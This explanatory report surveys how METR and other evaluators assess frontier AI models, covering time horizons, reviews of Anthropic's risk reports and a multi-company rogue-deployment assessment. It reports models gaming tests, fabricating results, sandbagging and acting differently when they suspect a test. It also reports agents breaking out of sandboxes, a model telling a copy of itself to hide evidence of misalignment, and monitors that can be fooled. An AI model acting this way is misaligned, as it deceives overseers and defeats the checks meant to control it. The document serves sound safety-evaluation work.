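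A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 16 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The figure describes a particular set of tasks, mostly in software, so it does not mean that the model can do any job that takes a person two working days. A different set of tasks could give a very different number.

The method also requires the model to fail some tasks. The 50% point is easy to locate when a model solves the short tasks and fails the long ones. If it solves nearly all of them, the researchers have to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In November 2025, METR could still estimate a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Seven months later, it could not estimate one for OpenAI's next flagship.

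### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also provided the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in its Codex coding software, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire from earlier that year. METR went further in its conclusions than it would with Opus 5.5, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework and commenting on how well the company could detect misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR published it.

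METR started to measure Sol's horizon on Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this version keeps the original method but has more tasks. The model cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate.

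The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill the task was not designed to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

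METR considered none of the numbers from its own test robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI R&D or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This means METR reached its main conclusion about capability partly by trusting the developer's figures. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

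### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR's update of 20 November 2026 covers public models and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate from March 2025.

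Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. An evaluator timing people on a week-long task has to find experts and pay each for a week, and a single attempt gives only a rough idea of the typical time. Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the horizon would be twice as long too. The doubling time would be less affected, as long as the error stayed the same from one model to the next.

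METR's longest-running measure covers tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, because a computer can reward correct solutions automatically. Training a model to choose promising research directions is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether a choice was good. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore overstate progress on this kind of work.

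METR added some tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of improvement, however. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It is difficult to establish a trend from so few tasks, especially when the scores depend on human opinion. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify.

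OpenAI's experience suggests the same. Two days before METR's update, Newsroom America reports, the company wrote that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this gap. It may exist because employees' requests can depend on context that a self-contained test does not need. The author and investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal describes, estimated that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those for real work at Google and 41 times as long as those at OpenAI. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because they combine data from different companies with an extrapolation.

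AI R&D involves both kinds of work, so a better speedrun score cannot by itself settle whether a model could fully automate it. In its November 2026 summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the model's speedrun result and what Anthropic had shared. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI R&D, but thought it unlikely.

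### What other evaluators add

METR's tests provide little evidence about whether a model can attack computer networks or help someone make a virus, so developers go to specialists to test for those abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps lets the institute measure improvement before any model can complete the whole attack.

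In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private evaluator Irregular reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard cyber challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The UK institute uses time horizons to track the trend in cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

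SecureBio helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, found that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored 43.8%. The test measures knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks, and comparison with experts makes a model's score easier to interpret. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, so a high score cannot show how much a novice could achieve with the model's help.

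Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and in 2025 it ran an experiment on scheming with OpenAI. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) put models in situations where they could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. The researchers then trained the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

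The researchers could not be sure how much of that improvement was real. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce misleadingly safe results. Evaluators call this problem evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real use. The evaluator would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, but the rate after release would be 10% if the model always recognised real use correctly.

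Tests of ability can fail for the same reason if the model has a motive to score badly, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". It is harder to detect than ordinary failure because the transcript may show only a wrong answer.

Reading the chain of thought can partly reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested. METR saw substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, including reasoning about the test environment. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not mention the difference. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test can therefore miss many cases.

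Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model mentioned being in a test more often than some recent models had. Anthropic responded with pilot use inside the company and with simulated environments that it believed the model could not tell from real ones, and the results looked good. Mowshowitz doubted that this counted as mitigating the problem. The results give some evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but only if Anthropic was right about what the model could recognise. A developer can build such environments more easily than an outsider with two weeks of API access, because it can draw on its own records of real use.

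OpenAI told METR about internal incidents of misbehaviour by Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the company had caught and reported these incidents. It reasoned that more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too, partly because OpenAI avoids training the model on its chain of thought in ways that would teach it to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It considered this impossible to check in an ordinary predeployment evaluation, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

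### Tests without the developer's involvement

In 2025, METR tested the DeepSeek and Qwen models only after their release, so no company had a contractual right to edit METR's three reports. In the last report, from June, METR judged that the newer DeepSeek models could act autonomously about as well as the best models from late 2024.

The developers of these models had published the weights, so an evaluator could fine-tune the models or examine their internals without asking anyone. This is deeper access than most evaluators have had to closed models before release, but it does not include the developer's internal records or interviews with its staff. An outsider working without the developer's help can test a closed model only through the commercial product.

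Independent testing also makes it easier to compare companies, because an evaluator can run the same tests on every model on sale. It is awkward for an evaluator to publish a ranking that embarrasses a company it depends on for early access. But the results of independent testing come only after release, sometimes long after. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may not measure a public model's time horizon for some time, or at all.

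## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk report

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report, a long written argument about how much danger its models and practices pose. METR produces the evidence itself when it tests a model, but a risk report already contains Anthropic's evidence and its argument that the risk is low. When METR reviews the report, it checks whether the evidence is sound, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing passages from the public version.

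A review can cover questions that testing a model cannot answer, such as how closely the developer monitors its AI agents. But the reviewer relies on the developer for most of the facts and starts from the risks the developer chose to discuss.

METR rates each main claim on whether Anthropic supplied enough information and whether the reasoning supports the claim, then states whether it agrees. It calls an issue "significant" if it casts real doubt on a claim but does not change the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably change that conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in its first three published reviews.

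### The pilot on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic's first report of this kind, from summer 2025, covered sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

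METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report with the proposed redactions marked, and the team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR then sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, though METR could not publish the answers. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that nobody had seen it deliberately fail a test.

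To check Anthropic's claims, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen what the company had written. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

METR also asked for more detail on five points, including training pressure on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic had first told METR that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that its claim might be wrong, and revised parts of its report.

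METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for "effective compute", although Anthropic explained some of its method. These figures estimate how much computing power a model's performance would have required if algorithms had not improved, and they helped to show how far Opus 4 was from earlier models.

METR judged the redactions justified on balance, since the missing details could plausibly have helped competitors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had shared an effective compute estimate with METR, and added some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

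On 28 October METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low. It still had three significant objections:

- Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without writing about them. Anthropic had argued that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but keeping quiet about a goal may be a simple habit that a model picks up in training.
- The model might also recognise tests without saying so, which would weaken the alignment assessment that Anthropic relied on heavily.
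- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. At a company that took no precautions, existing models might be able to do either.

METR thought the first two possibilities were unlikely to matter much in practice, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had revised its report to deal with many of the original issues, so the public could not see most of the problems METR had found.

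### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR changed this practice in its next review by publishing two versions. Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both drafts and recommended that readers use its review of the first, because that review covered the report as METR originally received it.

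METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the 3 March draft, lists two significant and six minor objections that Anthropic's revisions had resolved. One significant objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous goals, although such goals could also come from other stages of training. In the other, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly, ideally in a testable form, what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

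METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". One of its two main objections was that Anthropic's alignment assessment might miss bad behaviour, because many of the test scenarios were artificial and METR expected that models could recognise them as such. While measuring time horizons, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models for cheating in exactly the same way. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

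The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mostly on a small survey of its own employees, and that survey became the main subject of METR's next review.

Anthropic and METR settled some smaller points in private correspondence. Anthropic had used AI to scan its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had done a basic check of those. This led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.

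In another answer, Anthropic disclosed problems with the method of a test in which Opus 4.6 tried to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws.

### A survey of sixteen employees

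In May 2026 METR published its review of a different argument about Opus 4.6, from the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It focused on AI research, which it understands best and treats as an early indicator for other fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore could not automate research.

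Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show that it was incapable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding.

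The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

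Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify their answers and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

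METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR called this a miscount and a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

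The follow-up may also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered each of these issues minor, as well as the small sample. It was more concerned about the 50% option and about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. Its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that they can.

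Even a much better survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously and create the danger that Anthropic was trying to rule out. METR also thought that AI would probably automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly, which Anthropic had not done.

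### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough and, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

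METR could consistently agree with Anthropic's conclusion while finding its argument bad. But much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of evidence from public use, and it never gets that evidence if it keeps the model for internal use. METR's agreement also did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished its review.

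METR again wrote two versions. In the updated one, it dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to make two changes to the report. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered the survey question, and would describe the improvements it asked about as "modest", as the survey had. The report would then describe the survey accurately, but the survey would be no better as evidence, and METR kept its other objections. For future reports, METR recommended a larger and more neutrally worded survey, and measures that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and AI research spending.

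### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It was 186 pages long and, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covered the situation as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

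METR reviewed these two sections separately and with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers used only the internal version of the report. They had started before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR and did not benefit from it. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. In the report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its case that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR had raised this concern in both of its earlier sabotage reviews.

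The other review, of the section on automated research, came out on 5 November. METR carried it out alongside its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The review's central question was whether Anthropic had reached an early-warning threshold in its safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, or be about to become so. It must also be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than more computing power or other resources.

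In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

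The central estimate was only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. The public wording was consistent with the estimate but did not show how close it was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator could not have found this problem by only testing the models, because it lay in the difference between two versions of a document.

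In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. The two judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk is high. However, METR published its judgment 16 weeks after the date the report covered, and a warning that late is much less useful if AI progress is speeding up.

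In the week of METR's review, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from METR's findings that the company had apparently already crossed it.

### Dependence on honest answers

All of these reviews assume that the developer answers in good faith, and they would fail if the developer tried to game them. Two of the most useful corrections, on chain-of-thought training and the missing survey answer, came from Anthropic after METR asked for details. A less honest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little chance of finding out. In the pilot, METR's independent check on the company's answers was one interview.

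A developer can also mislead a reviewer without lying, by leaving out a problem that the reviewer does not know to ask about. METR tried to guard against this in the pilot's checklist by asking Anthropic to confirm that its researchers would consider nothing else essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. It also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, which would give those who knew the facts a chance to notice a false answer.

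## Assessments of a whole company

In a company-level assessment, the evaluator chooses the question and requests evidence about the developer's internal models, safeguards and practices together. When METR reviews a risk report, by contrast, Anthropic has already decided which risks to discuss and what evidence to offer. A company-level assessment covers a period of time and does not have to coincide with a release. METR carried out two in 2026, one on whether AI agents inside four companies could escape human control and the other on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

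### Why a test at launch can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the main argument for such assessments. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, and can do so before the developer sells it. Testing before sale makes more sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers, which is why manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards.

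METR described three ways an AI model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the model's weights and use it without safeguards. Employees could misuse it, for ideological reasons or for their own benefit. The model could also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights off the company's hardware or persuading people to help it, and it might do this even during training. If employees have already used a model for months, a test shortly before release cannot prevent harm it did in that time.

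Even if a company withdraws a model from sale or stops its staff from using it, somebody can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It also called for better security, monitoring of internal use, and disclosure of dangerous capabilities, even in unreleased models. It still considered predeployment tests necessary because they can prevent harm by customers, such as cybercrime.

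A launch test misses more when a company uses its best models heavily before release, because more can go wrong than if employees only tried a model for a few days. By early 2026, METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside the largest developers.

A developer could partly address the problem by running the same tests earlier. But the risk also depends on the company's security and, as Apollo argued, on its monitoring, both of which cover many models at once and change between releases. In November 2025, METR announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control for each company "as an entity", and to combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which assessed risk as well as testing ability, inspired the plan.

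### The Frontier Risk Report

METR piloted whole-company assessments with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May as the Frontier Risk Report.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies had no right to veto that report, though any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving any disclosures.

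The report assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent with access to a company's servers might start copies of itself and keep them working on something nobody asked for.

METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take, and a test of the model's abilities covers only these. Motive is whether agents might attempt such actions, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so a company can be fairly safe with a very capable model if the model has no motive or the safeguards are good.

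To assess the means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered how the companies used agents, what the public knew about AI's performance in real work, and what evidence was notably missing. If agents could already run large businesses unaided, for instance, there would probably be public examples.

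Agents did best on work where progress is easy to verify, such as finding security flaws or making code run faster. In these areas they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR, agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

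They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Technical skill alone may be enough for an agent to start a rogue deployment, but it would need these other abilities to keep the deployment going while people were looking for it.

### Evidence of motive and opportunity

METR's evidence about motive came mostly from what agents had done. It collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests, and rated each for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Deceptiveness includes lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent can score high on one scale and low on the other, for example by breaking rules openly or lying about something minor.

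URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a digest of METR's findings, reports that agents also cheated in 16% of their apparent successes on long tasks.

METR considered what behaviour the companies' training methods might reward, and what the companies had learned from experiments with "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw so they can study it. It gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure bad tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

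METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Some of these actions were egregious, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had acted egregiously to gain long-term power. The evidence of a motive for rogue deployment is therefore indirect. An agent that breaks rules to complete its work might start unauthorised copies of itself for the same reason, but METR did not report that any had done so.

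The evidence about opportunity was more encouraging. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. METR based this partly on information about the models' architecture. None of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. METR also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be.

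A monitor is much less useful if training has taught a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also found that the monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR and other evaluators have also tested some developers' internal monitoring directly and found weaknesses.

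### Small rogue deployments, but not robust ones

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

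METR had not found a rogue deployment, and "plausibly" does not correspond to a specific probability. The finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust assumes that the company investigates it or tries to shut it down. If nobody suspects anything, a small deployment might last much longer.

This finding also depends on agents remaining poor at stealth and strategy. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A company's most capable internal model may change several times between releases, so periodic assessments are better suited to such a fast-changing risk than assessments tied to each release.

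METR stated an upper limit on the risk with fewer caveats than in its earlier work. It could not establish such a limit in June, when it only tested Claude Mythos 5. A company-level assessment can sometimes establish an upper limit even when the model solves every available test, because the evaluator can also consider monitoring and the model's weaknesses in other kinds of work.

The public report is less useful for judging any one company. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four, so a customer or regulator cannot use it to tell which had the weakest monitoring.

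### Measuring the pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's second company-level assessment was a study inside Anthropic that ended in October 2026. METR staff interviewed employees and examined internal data to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what Anthropic supplied. The material included metrics on pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees. Brinsa points out that these dates put models the company never released on the same timeline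 as public ones.

Accounts of the study differ on whether METR could use the unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR did not have "unrestricted access" to them, which could mean it had some. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to them. METR's own description supports Brinsa's account, since it mentions benchmark scores for internal models but not use of the models.

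The confusion may come from METR's other work. On 1 September METR published its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had tested through an API under an "unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment". For the acceleration study, however, METR relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

### How the capability index works

The main public evidence for acceleration comes from the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. An index is necessary because no single benchmark stays useful for long. By 2026, every new model may score close to 100% on a test that was hard in 2024, so the test can no longer show which model is better.

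The index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, it uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR's time horizon to describe a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Old and new models do not have to take the same tests, as long as enough models in between have taken both the old and the new tests.

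According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the method, Anthropic's version (the AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It also uses Epoch's public data, but so few results link the two datasets that AECI scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's. Outsiders have had little to check because Anthropic introduced the AECI with Claude Mythos Preview but shared the results only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, explains that the consultant had to extract the values from the image.

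To detect acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time, fit a straight line to each of the two periods, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) reads the later trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate of the ratio is 1.9, so the earlier trend would be about 15 points a year. At the later rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

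METR also tried other ways of analysing the data:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using other evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

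The confidence interval in the first row makes the result look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty that comes from choosing which models to include or from the assumptions behind the index.

Those assumptions matter because capability has no natural unit. Nobody can directly check whether an improvement from 150 to 160 points is as large as one from 160 to 170. The answer depends partly on the analyst's assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. A different assumption can stretch the upper part of the scale, where the newest models are, and make recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption produced the range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

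According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower when all developers were included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

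### A jump or a lasting change

The index can also rise quickly because of one unusually large advance, after which progress returns to its old pace. Mowshowitz says that, with only the public models, one could argue that this had happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The scores of newer internal models made that explanation much less likely. They also raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

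The truth could be a mixture of a jump and a faster trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph without the Sonnet models, which are smaller than Anthropic's flagships, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but extending METR's line into the future would overestimate progress. The comparison would also exaggerate the change if Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly before late 2025.

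METR based its conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled on both the AECI and evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version. Most of the team agreed with the conclusion, though not everyone. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's evidence from public models alone, and reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly. This offers some support for the conclusion, but rapid progress in public models does not show that Anthropic's own pace has doubled. The AECI mainly covers well-specified tasks, so it could overstate progress on research that is harder to grade.

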